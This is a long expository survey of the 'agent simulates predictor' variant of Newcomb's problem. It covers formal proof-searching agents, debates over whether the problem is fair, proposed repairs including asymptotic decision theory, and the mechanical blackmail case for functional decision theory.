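An agent who can run her predictor's program can calculate what the predictor forecast, and so what box B contains, before she chooses, even if the box is opaque. In April 2010, Drescher proposed a version of Newcomb's problem, called "agent simulates predictor" (ASP), in which this ability leaves her almost a million dollars worse off. He credited Wei Dai and others, who had already discussed prisoner's dilemmas with a similar difficulty, and described his own part as distilling it. Slepnev then wrote a mathematical version in a 2011 post, *Example decision theory problem*.

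### How the stronger agent loses

The predictor in this problem has little computing power. It predicts the agent's choice from a general description of which decision theory she follows and how much she can compute, without simulating her. The agent follows UDT and has enough computing power to run the predictor's entire program. The boxes and payoffs are the same as in the standard Newcomb's problem, and box B is opaque.

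1. The agent runs the predictor's program and learns its forecast. That forecast now has probability 1 for her, and it keeps probability 1 whichever action she supposes she will take.
2. With the forecast fixed, taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more than taking only box B, whether box B is full or empty. So she takes both.
3. The predictor cannot repeat her calculation, but it doesn't need to. It knows that she will run its program, and that whatever she finds, she will prefer the extra $1,000. It forecasts that she will take both and leaves box B empty.
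4. Her simulation shows the empty box. She takes both boxes and leaves with $1,000.

An agent too weak to run the predictor's program can't calculate the forecast and treat it as fixed when she decides. If she reasons that the forecast will match her decision, she takes only box B, and a predictor who can follow that reasoning will have put $1,000,000 in it. Even a program whose only instruction is "take box B" gets the $1,000,000, because the predictor can easily tell what it will do.

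The problem is consistent, although one early reader thought that it contradicts itself. He argued that we assume the predictor foresees the agent's choice when we work out the predictor's move, but assume the forecast would be the same whatever she chose when we work out hers. Both assumptions can hold together. The agent takes both boxes, the predictor foresees this, and her simulation correctly reproduces the forecast. The open question is what forecast she should imagine when she supposes that she takes only box B.

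The agent learns what the predictor will do by running it step by step, while the predictor reasons about agents of her type. A commenter on *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* asks why this difference should matter if both are always right. Slepnev answers that one can make the distinction precise and then prove that the two parties behave differently. He recommends Drescher's original description for an explanation without mathematics.

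### Two formal versions

A formal model by Slepnev represents the agent and the predictor as programs that search for proofs. One has more computing power and the other has stronger axioms. How many boxes the agent takes depends on which program has which advantage.

The weaker axioms are those of Peano arithmetic (PA), which suffice to check any calculation that a program completes. The stronger axioms are those of ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which can serve as a foundation for nearly all of mathematics. ZFC proves that PA is sound, meaning that everything PA proves is true. PA cannot prove the same of ZFC, because by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem PA cannot prove even its own consistency if it is consistent, and the consistency of ZFC is a stronger claim.

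Both versions rely on the same lemma. Take a program F that returns either 1 or 2, and suppose ZFC has a short proof that F stops within N steps. Then ZFC also has a short proof of this statement: F returns 1 if and only if PA proves that F returns 1. A "short" proof has a length of roughly log N, about the number of symbols needed to write N.

- Suppose that PA proves that F returns 1. ZFC proves that PA is sound, so F does return 1.
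- Suppose that F returns 1. It does so within N steps, so somebody with enough paper could write out every step of the run, and PA can check each one. That record is a PA proof that F returns 1.

The record may be enormous, but the ZFC proof doesn't contain it. It only uses the general fact that such a record exists for every program that stops. One reader pointed out that the record grows faster with N than originally estimated, because each line has to describe the contents of the program's memory. The argument still works in both versions, since whichever program uses PA has no limit on proof length.

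The agent in both versions looks for a proof that one of its actions leads to $1,001,000, and takes that action if it finds one. Otherwise it looks for a proof that an action leads to $1,000,000, then $1,000, then $0. If every search fails, it takes both boxes. The predictor looks for a proof that the agent takes only box B or a proof that it takes both. It fills box B if it finds a proof that the agent takes only box B, and otherwise leaves it empty.

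**The agent uses ZFC.** In this version, the agent searches ZFC proofs up to length N, and the predictor searches PA proofs without limit. Applied to the agent, the lemma gives a short ZFC proof that the agent takes only box B if and only if PA proves that it does. Those are the circumstances in which the predictor fills the box. So, for a large enough N, the agent's search covers proofs of two statements:

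- If the agent takes only box B, it gets $1,000,000.
- If the agent takes both boxes, it gets $1,000.

The agent also cannot find a proof of a higher payoff. If it found a proof that taking both boxes yields $1,001,000, it would take both. ZFC could verify this choice, and would then prove both that the payoff was $1,001,000 and that it was $1,000. If ZFC is consistent, no such proof exists, and the same reasoning rules out proofs of the other false payoffs. The agent therefore finds the proof about $1,000,000 and takes only box B. Because the agent's run ends, PA can check it, so the predictor finds a proof that the agent takes only box B and fills the box.

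This agent knows how the forecast depends on its action but never learns what the forecast is. If a ZFC proof within the agent's limit showed that the box was full, the agent would take both boxes, and the proof would be wrong.

**The agent uses PA.** The predictor searches ZFC proofs up to length N, and the agent searches all PA proofs. The lemma now applies to the predictor, because the predictor's search is the limited one.

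1. Suppose that the predictor fills box B. PA can check the predictor's run, so PA proves that taking both boxes yields $1,001,000, and the agent's search for that sum succeeds. Since PA is sound, the action that the agent takes must really yield $1,001,000. Only taking both boxes does.
2. Suppose that the predictor leaves box B empty. PA can check this too, and proves that taking both boxes yields $1,000. No action yields more, so the searches for larger sums fail, and the agent takes both boxes.
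3. The agent therefore takes both boxes in either case. ZFC has a short proof of all this, which relies on the soundness of PA. The predictor finds the proof and leaves box B empty.

No ordinary program could act as this agent, because it has to finish a fruitless search through infinitely many proofs before it starts the next search. *Agent Simulates Predictor using Second-Level Oracles*, a follow-up to the original model, avoids this difficulty by using halting oracles. It adds to PA every true statement that all whole numbers have some property, provided a program can check the property for each number, and gets the same two results.

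The PA agent's mistake, if it is one, is the value it assigns to taking only box B. PA proves "if the agent takes only box B, it gets nothing", because running the predictor shows that the box is empty. PA does not prove the same sentence with $1,000,000 in place of nothing. The statement it does prove follows from the box's contents and doesn't require a proof that the agent will refuse to take one box, so it isn't spurious in the sense of the previous section.

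PA has no proof that the agent takes both boxes. If it did, it could also prove that taking only box B yields $1,001,000, since anything follows from a false supposition. The agent's first search would then succeed, and it would act on a proof of a payoff that an empty box cannot provide. The order of the searches therefore protects the agent from proofs about its own behaviour, but it still loses because it settles the forecast by a calculation that doesn't involve its own decision. The ZFC agent reasons from its action to the forecast and then to the payoff, whereas the PA agent starts with the forecast already known, so only the $1,000 still depends on its action.

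### Whether taking both boxes is a mistake

Drescher thinks the stronger agent's theory has failed. The agent would do better with a theory that takes only box B in this problem, provided the predictor could tell that it does. Her current theory is not reflectively consistent, since she would rewrite herself if she had the chance before the predictor made its forecast.

A critic replied that the predictor might as well be a rock, since its forecast doesn't depend on the agent's decision. Drescher agreed that this is true in UDT's sense of "depend". But the dispute is about whether that is the right sense to use in making decisions, and he thought UDT's own answer wasn't enough to settle that.

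Slepnev's earlier program for Newcomb's problem made this question easy to miss, because it runs the agent's own code to fill the boxes. The weak predictor contains only an argument about agents like her, so an agent who looks for copies of her own code will find none. Drescher had already raised the general difficulty with Dai's proposal. He rewrote the version of the problem with transparent boxes so that the predictor examines a fixed description of the agent, and showed that Dai's theory then recommends taking both boxes. He agreed that Dai's way of writing the problem was correct, but wanted a principle that explained why.

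The FDT formula has the same gap. If the agent's graph has an arrow from her decision function to the forecast, she takes only box B, even if she has calculated the forecast. Without the arrow, she takes both boxes. The formula doesn't specify whether to include the arrow when the predictor has only reasoned about her.

#### The defence from unproved axioms

The commenter mentioned at the start of the report suggested a more specific defence of two-boxing, without fully endorsing it. When the PA agent runs the predictor, it sees the predictor find a ZFC proof that the agent takes both boxes. Anyone who trusts ZFC can conclude that it will. But PA does not prove that ZFC is even consistent, so as far as PA can show, the predictor may have relied on inconsistent axioms and its forecast may be worthless. The agent therefore seems to have little reason to give up $1,000.

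Better axioms would not help the agent, which weakens the defence. Suppose that the agent used a system that proves ZFC sound, and kept enough computing power to check the predictor's run. Steps 1 and 2 of the argument about the PA agent would still apply, because they require only that the agent's own system be sound and able to check that run. The agent would therefore take both boxes whether box B were full or empty. A predictor with sound axioms could not prove that the agent takes only one box, so it would leave box B empty. This agent has every reason to trust the predictor and still gets $1,000, so doubt about ZFC does not cause the loss, though it may excuse the PA agent.

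The commenter also found the PA agent's reasoning worrisome because PA proves that one-boxing pays nothing but doesn't prove that it pays $1,000,000. If PA proved both, the fault would be the familiar one with false suppositions, and if it proved neither, the agent would merely lack information.

#### The comparison with transparent boxes

A simpler defence of two-boxing is that the agent knows what is in the box. A causal decision theorist can say this, but it is awkward for a functional decision theorist, who leaves the $1,000 even when she can see that the other box is full. One participant in the discussion of ASP observed that being able to simulate the predictor is no different from having transparent boxes. Another asked why UDT wouldn't take only box B even after calculating that it was empty, by the same reasoning that makes it pay the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker.

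The reply was that agents using the existing formal versions of UDT find no proof that one-boxing leads to a forecast of one-boxing. These agents choose as if their observations could have been different, but they treat the results of their calculations as fixed. A proponent who wants to keep both verdicts has to explain why learning a fact by calculation should affect the decision differently from learning the same fact by observation.

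Drescher, writing about a related problem for TDT, doubted that there is a meaningful difference between observing a physical fact and learning a mathematical one. His example is an automatic theorem prover that reports that a conjecture is true. The person who reads the screen has made a physical observation, but she has surely also learned some mathematics. Suppose that a predictor has simulated the universe in enough detail to establish that box B will contain the million, and tells the agent so. Without looking in the box, she can rely on a mathematical fact about the laws of physics and the initial conditions. If Drescher is right, it is hard to defend both leaving the $1,000 when she sees the million and taking it when she calculates that the million is there.

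#### Whether extra power should ever hurt

A more capable agent can do worse for ordinary reasons. *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* discusses a bargaining game in which a human exploits a superhuman predictor by writing down a greedy demand. One commenter finds this no more surprising than the fact that extra options can hurt a player whose opponent knows about them. The commenter cites Thomas Schelling, who showed that players often benefit from visibly giving up an option. Another commenter observes that a rock resting on the accelerator would beat any intelligent opponent at chicken, the game in which the driver who swerves loses.

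In those games, one player's gain comes at the other's expense, and perhaps no theory could protect a good predictor from a stubborn opponent. But the predictor in ASP gains nothing by leaving the box empty, and it would fill the box for any agent it could predict would take only that box. So the bargaining comparison shows that computing power can be a handicap, but not that the agent had to lose in ASP.

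### Whether the problem is complete and fair

Drescher's description leaves out part of the predictor's rule. The gap arises because the agent can respond differently to different forecasts, as it can when the boxes are transparent. One participant drew this as a game with four policies and noticed that the description determines the forecast for only two of them. In the table, *x* and *y* are the probabilities that the predictor forecasts one box for the other two.

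| Agent's policy | Chance that the predictor forecasts one box | Agent's expected winnings |
|---|---|---|
| Take only B whatever the forecast | 1 | $1,000,000 |
| Do what the forecast says | *x* | $1,000 + $999,000*x* |
| Do the opposite of the forecast | *y* | $1,001,000*y* |
| Take both whatever the forecast | 0 | $1,000 |

The participant guessed that the usual reading sets both *x* and *y* to zero. Taking only box B is then the best policy. It remains the best unless *y* exceeds 1000/1001, in which case the contrarian policy of doing the opposite of the forecast is better.

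So the problem does need a fuller statement, and the participant proposed one. The predictor would look only for proofs, up to a certain length, that the agent takes one box, and would fill box B if and only if it found one. Slepnev's formal model also specifies what happens when no proof is found. But an agent who takes the highest payoff she can prove will still take both boxes once she can check the predictor's run, whatever rule produced the forecast. One-boxing comes out best in the table only because the table already makes the forecast depend on her whole policy, and the participant admitted that a further theory is needed to explain why the diagram should be drawn that way.

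#### Leong's question

Yudkowsky and Soares could not construct a fair problem in which FDT loses. If ASP is fair, it is such a problem, at least for versions of FDT that take both boxes. In *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a fair problem* (2018), Chris Leong asked other LessWrong users about this. He agrees that Newcomb's problem is fair but doubts that ASP is, because its predictor can reliably forecast only agents whose algorithms are simple enough for it to understand.

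Suppose, for example, that two agents both take only box B. The first decides by reasoning that the weak predictor can follow, and the second by a calculation far too long for it. The predictor fills the box for the first agent but perhaps not for the second, although they act the same way. Yudkowsky and Soares's informal definition of fairness says that the agent's behaviour alone should determine how she fares, so by that definition the problem is unfair to the second agent.

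The problem is less clearly unfair to the agent who loses in Drescher's story. She isn't too complicated for the predictor, which correctly forecasts that she will take both boxes. She gets what any agent would get if the predictor understood that they would take both. The charge of unfairness would excuse an agent who took one box for reasons the predictor couldn't follow, but she takes both. She can complain only that, to win, she would have had to take one box in a way the predictor could recognise, which is still a restriction on how she thinks.

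One commenter places ASP between Newcomb's problem and a game that rewards people for choosing options in alphabetical order. The outcome in ASP depends on how the agent computes, as it does in the alphabetical game. But an agent who maximises her winnings can win the alphabetical game only by setting that aim aside, whereas she might win ASP by finding a short enough argument for taking one box.

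Leong and one respondent disagree about what a definition of fairness is for. The respondent counts a problem as fair if it captures something about real situations, and regards ASP as a simplified form of real bargaining. Leong answers that real situations can be unfair too. He wants the definition to pick out a class of problems that is broad enough to be interesting and in which one algorithm could get the best result every time.

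One respondent had defined three such classes for UDT, all more or less equivalent, and reports that ASP fits none of them. The classes cover single-player games, programs with access to a halting oracle, and formulas in the logic of provability. He had not managed to define a fair class for programs without oracles, and he agrees with Leong that ASP doesn't seem fair in spirit. But his classes leave out limits on computing power, which are the subject of ASP, so its exclusion is due as much to how the classes are defined as to ASP itself.

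Another respondent believes that some decision theory could handle ASP without doing worse elsewhere. He can think of no reason to define a class of problems that excludes ASP, except to justify not solving it. But Leong's intuition is that doing well on problems like ASP means doing badly on others. The respondent then imagines combining a theory that succeeds on problems like ASP with one that succeeds on the rest. The combined theory would first work out which type of problem it faces and then use the theory suited to it.

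This argument assumes that sorting the problems is harmless, but the weak predictor must also foresee the result of the sorting. And if the agent has to simulate the predictor to recognise that she is in ASP, she already knows the forecast by the time she recognises it. The combined theory can work only if the agent can recognise the problem with little computation and the predictor can follow how she does it. That may be possible, but the argument doesn't prove it.

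#### A long series of predictions

ASP looks fairer as one of a long series of similar problems. A respondent to *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a fair problem* imagines that the agent and the predictor gain computing power each round, so that both know how all the earlier rounds went. The predictor is a logical inductor, and it eventually learns from experience any policy the agent keeps following, however complicated her source code is. Only her policy matters then, so the problem satisfies the informal definition of fairness.

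In the series, taking one box improves the later forecasts, which is an ordinary reason to do it. The strength of that reason depends on how much the agent cares about later rounds. Suppose the predictor expects her to repeat her last choice. Taking only box B costs her $1,000 now and brings her $1,000,000 in the next round, so it is worthwhile if she values a dollar in the next round at more than a tenth of a cent today. An agent who discounts the future more steeply should take both boxes.

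In another exchange, one researcher held that such an agent makes no mistake, since her values put nearly all the weight on the current round. Another agreed for cases where the predictor's initial guess is fixed or random, but disagreed for cases where the predictor has her source code and time to think before the series starts. An agent disposed to take one box would then earn more even in the first round, so impatience cannot justify taking both. He added that any series with a foreseeable end has the same problem in its last round. If the agent takes both boxes there, she has less reason to take one in the round before, and the same reasoning can extend back through many earlier rounds.

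His opponent replied that one cannot assume both that the agent is far more powerful than the predictor and that the predictor gets the first round right, because such an agent could calculate the forecast and do the opposite. The answer was that the agent could do this but has no motive to, so the predictor has no reason to expect it. The table supports this answer unless the predictor would very probably forecast one box for an agent who does the opposite of the forecast.

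The opponent also asked how the agent could know that the predictor would be right in the first round. She would have to learn this, perhaps by meeting many predictors, and would then also learn that one-boxing goes together with full boxes. A learning agent may well come to one-box this way, but Drescher's agent already has the predictor's program and can run it. The experience of a thousand earlier agents would not change the result of her simulation.

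### Declining to run the simulation

One reader of the early discussions proposed that an agent who foresees this could refuse to simulate the predictor. She would decide in the usual way and take one box, relying on the predictor to know that she will not simulate it. Her extra computing power would then do her no harm. The reply was that the existing formal versions of UDT had no concept of choosing to stop thinking. Treating ASP as a special case would be easy, but the researchers wanted a general theory under which an agent recognises when to stop.

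Another reader asked what would happen if the agent proved that relying on any proof longer than a certain length would leave her with only $1,000. She could prove this, but the formal agents of the time could not respond to it. They acted on the best payoff they had proved and had no rule for disregarding a valid proof because of how they found it. Generating the long proof does no harm by itself, since the agent could write out the whole simulation and still win if she ignored the result.

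One variant of ASP pays the agent nothing unless she writes out a full simulation of the predictor before she announces her choice. In a harsher variant, she needs the completed simulation to decrypt the rules of the game, so she doesn't know she is facing a version of Newcomb's problem until she has calculated the prediction. An agent who wins ordinary ASP by stopping early needs another method here. She must either settle on one box before she knows the question will arise, or disregard the result of the simulation.

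## Attempts to make a proof-searching agent take one box

An agent would win the agent simulates predictor (ASP) problem if it answered "one box" before it had time to simulate the predictor. A programmer could write that answer into the agent, but it is much harder to build an agent that works out for itself, early enough, that taking one box is better.

### A predictor that stops after N steps

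The limited predictor problem specifies exactly how weak the predictor is. The predictor runs the agent's program for N steps. If the program outputs a choice within those steps, the predictor predicts that choice. Otherwise it assumes that the agent will take both boxes and leaves box B empty. Because this predictor runs code instead of proving theorems, its predictions don't depend on the soundness of any axioms.

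Suppose that N is 1,000 and that two agents both take only box B. The first announces its choice at step 50, so the predictor fills the box and the agent collects $1,000,000. The second announces the same choice at step 5,000, but the predictor stops at step 1,000, assumes that this agent will take both boxes, and leaves box B empty. The second agent gets nothing, when taking both boxes would have earned it $1,000.

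| Agent announces its choice at | It takes only box B | It takes both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Step 50 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Step 5,000 | $0 | $1,000 |

The first agent can have a far more powerful computer than the predictor's without harm, as long as it answers before using the extra power. The second agent has lost the million by step 1,000, and from then on its best choice is to take both boxes.

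Of the two agents that take only box B, one gets $1,000,000 more than the other for the same action, which is the kind of unfairness Leong objected to. But the unfairness follows a simple pattern, since giving the same answer sooner never lowers the payoff. An agent can therefore choose its running time as well as its action, and look for the best combination of the two.

Slepnev's agent with a halting oracle takes one box if N is large enough and the predictor can run the agent's code, including the calls to the oracle. The agent passes all its hard questions to the oracle, which answers each one instantly, so the agent's own running time is provably short. If N is larger than this running time, there is a proof that the forecast will match the agent's choice, and the oracle finds it.

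An ordinary program has to search for that proof itself, and for most values of N the search takes too long. If N is about a million and its binary digits follow no pattern, the predictor's program has to contain about 20 binary digits to specify it. Any proof about the problem has to quote that program, so the proof is also longer than 20 binary digits. An agent that tries candidate proofs in order of length has to go through more than a million shorter strings first, so it uses up its N steps before it reaches a proof that works. A larger N doesn't help, because the shortest possible proof grows with the number of digits in N, and the search time grows exponentially with the length of the proof.

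This obstacle affects a program that has to discover from a description of the problem that one-boxing pays. A program that always takes box B avoids it and succeeds for every N large enough to let it finish. One reader who tried to write a counterexample got stuck defining what would count as a solution.

The search can succeed if N is enormous but has a short definition, such as a tower of exponents. The agent then looks for proofs of statements like "if I take only box B and finish within this many steps, I get $1,000,000". The number of steps is an upper bound on the agent's running time, which the agent can calculate from the length of the proofs it is searching. In one version, this bound is doubly exponential in the length of the proof the agent needs, so the agent wins when the predictor's code defines N with a triple exponential or something more compact. A commenter asked whether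 the statement has to mention the running time, since the limit would be implicit in any proof about the payoff. The proposer wasn't sure, but could not see a short proof that left it out.

### Deciding before the simulation is finished

The predictor in ASP reasons about the agent instead of running it, so the agent has to be both fast and easy to reason about. Vladimir Nesov's *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method* (2012) proposes a rule for each.

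- The predictor fills box B if and only if it proves that the agent takes only that box.
- The agent searches for proofs for M steps. If it proves in that time that the predictor fills the box, it takes both boxes.

The agent's rule looks self-defeating, and a commenter asked whether the predictor would just predict two-boxing. Nesov's answer uses the same trick as the diagonal rule. If the predictor's axioms are sound, it fills the box only for an agent that takes one box. If the agent proved within M steps that the box is full, it would take both boxes, so the box would not be full. An agent whose axioms are also sound therefore never finds such a proof in its first M steps. It may still find a proof that *if* it takes only box B, the predictor fills it. The agent then has a reason to take one box without having proved what the box contains.

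Wei Dai objected that if the predictor does fill the box, writing out every step of its calculation proves that it does, and an agent that searches all proofs up to a sufficient length must find this one. Nesov replied that the agent decides before its search gets that far. In the example of the predictor with 1,000 steps, an agent that finds the conditional proof and announces its choice at step 50 never reaches the proof that writes out the predictor's full calculation. The agent's short calculation may also be simple enough for the predictor to follow.

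The guarded period also has to be long enough to rule out spurious proofs. Nesov shows how to choose its length in the ordinary version of Newcomb's problem. Suppose the genuine proof that one-boxing yields $1,000,000 has length L, and there is also a spurious proof, no longer than L, that one-boxing yields nothing. One-boxing can't yield both amounts, so the two proofs can be combined into a proof that the agent doesn't take one box, which is only slightly longer than 2L. If the agent guards against all proofs up to that length, it would find the combined proof and respond by taking one box, making the proof's conclusion false. Sound axioms can't prove a false conclusion, so the spurious proof can't exist.

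One commenter noticed a gap in this argument. The length of the guarded period is part of the agent's program, so increasing it changes the program and may lengthen proofs about the program, including the one that determines L's value. Nesov accepted this possibility. The method needs a value of L that is still large enough after the guarded period is set.

Dai also asked how the agent would know which parts of the world it should avoid predicting. Nesov suggested that it might do this for all sorts of facts, provided it can still predict them on the assumption that it takes a particular action. He thinks this combination may be what it means to control a fact. In a prisoner's dilemma, for example, an agent could be unable to prove that its opponent cooperates, yet able to prove that the opponent cooperates if the agent does. But Nesov doesn't prove the main step for ASP, that the predictor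 and the agent both arrive at one-boxing, and lists it among his open problems.

### Stronger oracles

A halting oracle solves the limited predictor problem, but a stronger oracle does not necessarily solve ASP. In the model from *Agent Simulates Predictor using Second-Level Oracles*, the result depends on whether the agent or the predictor has the stronger oracle. A halting oracle determines whether an ordinary program halts, and a second-level oracle does the same for programs that can consult a halting oracle.

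In the first case, the agent uses an ordinary halting oracle to search for proofs in ZFC. The predictor has a second-level oracle and uses Peano arithmetic with the extra axioms described in the previous section. The agent's choice depends only on which of its searches succeed. If a search succeeds, the predictor can prove this by checking the proof that was found. If a search fails, the statement that it fails is one of the extra axioms, because whole numbers can encode proofs and the statement is therefore a true one about all whole numbers. The predictor's axioms therefore determine what the agent does. ZFC proves that these axioms determine the agent's choice, and the agent takes one box for the same reason as in the version without oracles.

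If the agent and the predictor exchange systems and oracles, the agent again calculates the forecast and takes both boxes, so stronger oracles don't fix the agent. An arbitrary limit on search length can't explain the failure, because neither side has one in this model and the agent still loses $999,000.

### Probabilities instead of proofs

The agent that uses Peano arithmetic cannot prove that the predictor's axioms are consistent. Another approach lets the agent assign probabilities to mathematical statements, including the statement that these axioms are consistent. The agent then calculates the expected payoff of each action, conditional on taking it, and takes the action with the highest.

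To see how this could help, let *c* be the probability that the predictor's axioms can be trusted, and make the pessimistic assumption that box B is empty if they can't. If *c* is the same whichever action the agent takes, then:

- One box is worth $1,000,000*c*.
- Both boxes are worth $1,000.

The agent should take one box if *c* is more than one in a thousand. Ordinary doubt about ZFC would be far too small to justify two-boxing.

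But *c* may not be the same for both actions. Suppose the agent is nearly certain that it will take one box and that the predictor has proved this. If the agent then supposes that it takes both, it has to explain how the predictor could have proved something false, and it may conclude that the predictor's axioms are inconsistent. On that supposition, the predictor has already filled box B because of its proof, so taking both boxes appears to be worth $1,001,000.

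A commenter raised this possibility and asked for a proof that the algorithm avoids it. The proposer, who had mentioned a similar concern, had no such proof and came to see the problem as more serious than it had first seemed. The algorithm would apparently behave sensibly only if the agent didn't trust itself too much. This would severely restrict an agent that makes a series of decisions, since it often has to count on making good decisions later. The proposer would have preferred to replace the conditional expectation with some kind of counterfactual, but had no coherent way to define one. Using probabilities makes the agent less sensitive to doubts about the axioms, but still gives the agent no way to determine what would be true if it did something it is almost certain not to do.

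### Asymptotic decision theory

Asymptotic decision theory, which came later, starts with a list of possible answers to that question. It applies to an endless series of decisions and uses a logical inductor to estimate payoffs. In *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)*, the LessWrong contributor Diffractor explains how the theory handles a repeated form of ASP. In each round, the agent gets $1,000,000 multiplied by the probability the predictor assigns to its taking one box, plus $1,000 if it takes both.

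An earlier theory based on logical inductors fails here. An agent following it occasionally tries an action at random to learn what would happen. Suppose it tries one-boxing in 1% of rounds and the predictor can't tell in advance which ones. The predictor then gives one-boxing a probability of 1% in every round, so the agent gets $10,000 whenever it takes one box and $11,000 whenever it takes both. It therefore learns to take both. As it experiments less, its winnings fall towards $1,000 a round.

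Asymptotic decision theory instead evaluates strategies with embedders, which are functions that take a strategy and return the payoff it would bring. In each round, the agent does the following.

1. It takes a finite list of embedders and checks what each one returns for the agent itself. It rejects those whose result differs from the payoff it expects to receive in reality. This check is called the reality filter.
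2. For each remaining embedder, it estimates how much the best available strategy would earn.
3. It chooses the embedder that promises the most and does what the best strategy in it would do.

An embedder is less likely to pass the filter in the next round if the payoff is lower than it estimated. In ASP, the correct embedder returns $1,000,000 for "always take one box" and $1,000 for "always take both", because the forecast changes with the strategy. An agent that learns to use this embedder takes one box every time. It doesn't need to experiment, and it can know the predictor's forecast.

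#### Choosing the wrong embedder

The agent succeeds only if it learns to use that embedder. Suppose the list also contains a second embedder, in which the strategy determines which boxes the agent takes but doesn't affect the forecast. This embedder also gives the right answer for the agent itself, so it passes the reality filter. When the predictor is more than 99.9% confident that the agent will take one box, the second embedder estimates a payoff of more than $1,000,000 for taking both. The agent follows the higher estimate and takes both, which lowers the predictor's confidence until the first embedder's estimate is higher again. With these payoffs the cycle costs only about $1,000 a round, but the agent never settles on one box. In a discussion under Finnveden's *Formalising decision theory is hard* (2019), Abram Demski worries that a different learning agent might fail to settle in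 ASP for a similar reason.

The mistake can do more harm in a game of chicken between two identical agents. *Where does ADT Go Wrong?* attributes it to the reality filter, which tests an embedder on the agent as a whole. The post suggests testing the embedder on the policy that the agent finally selects, which would reject any embedder that predicts a higher payoff than that policy can get. Diffractor disputes an earlier argument that the theory makes such agents crash, because it rests on confusing an agent that considers a single embedder with one that considers three. But Diffractor's follow-up, *When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well* (2018), finds that agents using the revised version do sometimes crash, because they rely on an embedder in which the opponent's move doesn't vary with their own, and both drive straight ahead.

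The follow-up adds a second filter. An embedder's payoff for an action must agree with what the agent expects to receive given that it takes that action, unless the agent is very unlikely to use the embedder. Diffractor proves that, with both filters, the agent's average shortfall from the best strategy tends to zero. The proof assumes that the list is finite, that it includes an accurate embedder which passes both filters, and that the agent's estimates of its payoffs become accurate on average. The assumption that an accurate embedder passes both filters is hard to guarantee, and Diffractor sees it as the largest obstacle to extending the proof to a growing list.

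An agent with an endless list of embedders can also be too optimistic. Diffractor imagines a button that, under one embedder, gives a reward every time. Under another, the rewards start after one electric shock, under a third after two, and so on. If the button actually gives a shock every time, the agent keeps pressing it, because there is always some embedder under which the next press starts the rewards. A commenter suggested penalising complicated embedders, as some methods for choosing among infinitely many gambles do.

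#### Problems designed to defeat the theory

An earlier version of asymptotic decision theory included a theorem that its method of choosing strategies does at least as well as any single strategy on its list. *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* shows that this theorem is false. In one counterexample, a player wins by making the same move as an opponent who uses the same probabilities. Always choosing the first of two moves wins every time, as does always choosing the second. The original rule mixes these strategies evenly because they are equally good, so the player matches the opponent only half the time.

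Another counterexample involves a predictor who tries to defeat this agent. She correctly predicts which of two boxes it will take and puts $1,000 in the other one. One box is also shiny, which the agent values at $10. The agent always sees that the other box would have earned more, so it ends up taking each box about half the time. It averages about $5 a round, while someone who always took the same box from these same pairs would average about $500.

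Every agent that takes the same box in a given round gets the same payoff, so the problem is fair under the theorem's definition. Diffractor tried a narrower definition, under which the agent must never expect to do better by choosing its actions for some other world. The rigged game doesn't meet this definition, but a version that penalises whoever is choosing the boxes does. The new definition still counts some problems as fair in which other decision theories do systematically worse than the one under study, so Diffractor considers it inadequate for general use.

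#### Why this series of problems?

Drescher's original agent chooses only once, but asymptotic decision theory guarantees results only over a long series of rounds. The guarantee implies little about any particular round. An agent could lose $999,000 in each of the first thousand rounds and never lose anything again. After a billion rounds, its average loss would be less than a dollar per round, and the average would keep falling towards zero.

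The choice of series also affects the answer. In the discussion under Finnveden's post, Vanessa Kosoy, an AI researcher, considers two repeated versions of ASP. If the predictor learns from the agent's past choices, as in the series described in the previous section, a learning agent eventually takes one box. If the predictor only analyses the agent's source code, the learning agent eventually takes both. A single encounter could belong to either series, and Drescher's description doesn't determine which one to use.

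Kosoy's general reason for preferring a series is that agents have to learn their models of the world, and learning normally takes repeated experience. She also doubts that a weak predictor reasoning from source code is a fair test. As an extreme example of such a predictor, she imagines a one-line program that always defects and whose code includes the claim that it does so only because it knows its opponent will. Demski agrees that some predictors are too weak to matter and that decision theory shouldn't ignore learning. But he points out that an agent using logical induction may have no relevant history to learn from, and can instead draw conclusions from similar, smaller problems that it has reasoned about but never faced. Someone still has to decide which problems count as similar, and advocates of two-boxing and one-boxing in ASP could each choose examples that support their answer.

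### What the repairs have in common

Each successful agent compares its actions without holding a calculated forecast fixed. The fast agent in the limited predictor problem answers before the predictor stops, and Nesov's agent would answer before it could complete a simulation. The successful agent in the oracle model can't calculate the forecast. Asymptotic decision theory lets the agent know the forecast but requires an embedder in which the forecast varies with the agent's strategy. The designer still has to supply something the agent can't derive from the problem alone, such as the length of a guarded period or a list of suitable embedders.

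Deciding early is harder in the variant from the end of the previous section, in which the agent must write out a full simulation of the predictor to receive any payoff. The proposer of the probabilistic approach suggested that the agent divide its output into its choice of boxes and the simulation, and make the choice early enough for the predictor to follow. The agent would need a way to decide which divisions to consider and how much computing power to spend on each part. It might also need to prove that it will produce the right simulation, which raises the problem of self-trust again. Leaving the simulation to a simpler subroutine could avoid this. The proposer had no good answer for the harsher variant, in which the agent needs the completed simulation to decrypt the rules of the game.

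## Mechanical blackmail and opponents who commit first

An agent that answers early can avoid calculating a forecast before it chooses, but this doesn't help an agent who opens a blackmail letter, because the letter shows that the blackmailer expects her to pay. Soares and Fallenstein devised a case of this kind, which Yudkowsky and Soares later restated as "mechanical blackmail".

### Why a functional decision theorist refuses

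A blackmailer has information that incriminates both himself and the agent. He has written a program that will publish it unless the agent wires him $1,000 within 24 hours. Publication would cost each of them $1,000,000. Once the program is running, he can't stop it. He wants the money but not the exposure, so he starts the program if and only if he predicts that the agent will pay when she hears of it. His predictions are perfect. The program sends the agent a letter when it starts, and she has just received one.

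In Soares and Fallenstein's original version, the agent is an AI system that trades on the stock market, and the blackmailer is a researcher with a copy of its source code. He has a virus that would cost each of them at least $150 million, and he demands $100 million not to release it.

Causal and evidential decision theorists both pay, because the program is already running and losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000. The blackmailer can foresee this, so he can safely blackmail them. If they knew about him in advance, both would pay for a way to bind themselves to refuse.

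An FDT agent refuses to pay even if she hasn't bound herself in advance. She compares the two outputs her decision procedure could give if she received the letter. If the output is "pay", the blackmailer foresees it, starts the program and takes her $1,000. If the output is "refuse", he foresees that too and never starts the program, so no letter comes and she loses nothing. Even if a letter did come, she would not want to become a causal decision theorist just long enough to pay, because she reasons that a procedure with that loophole would attract more blackmail.

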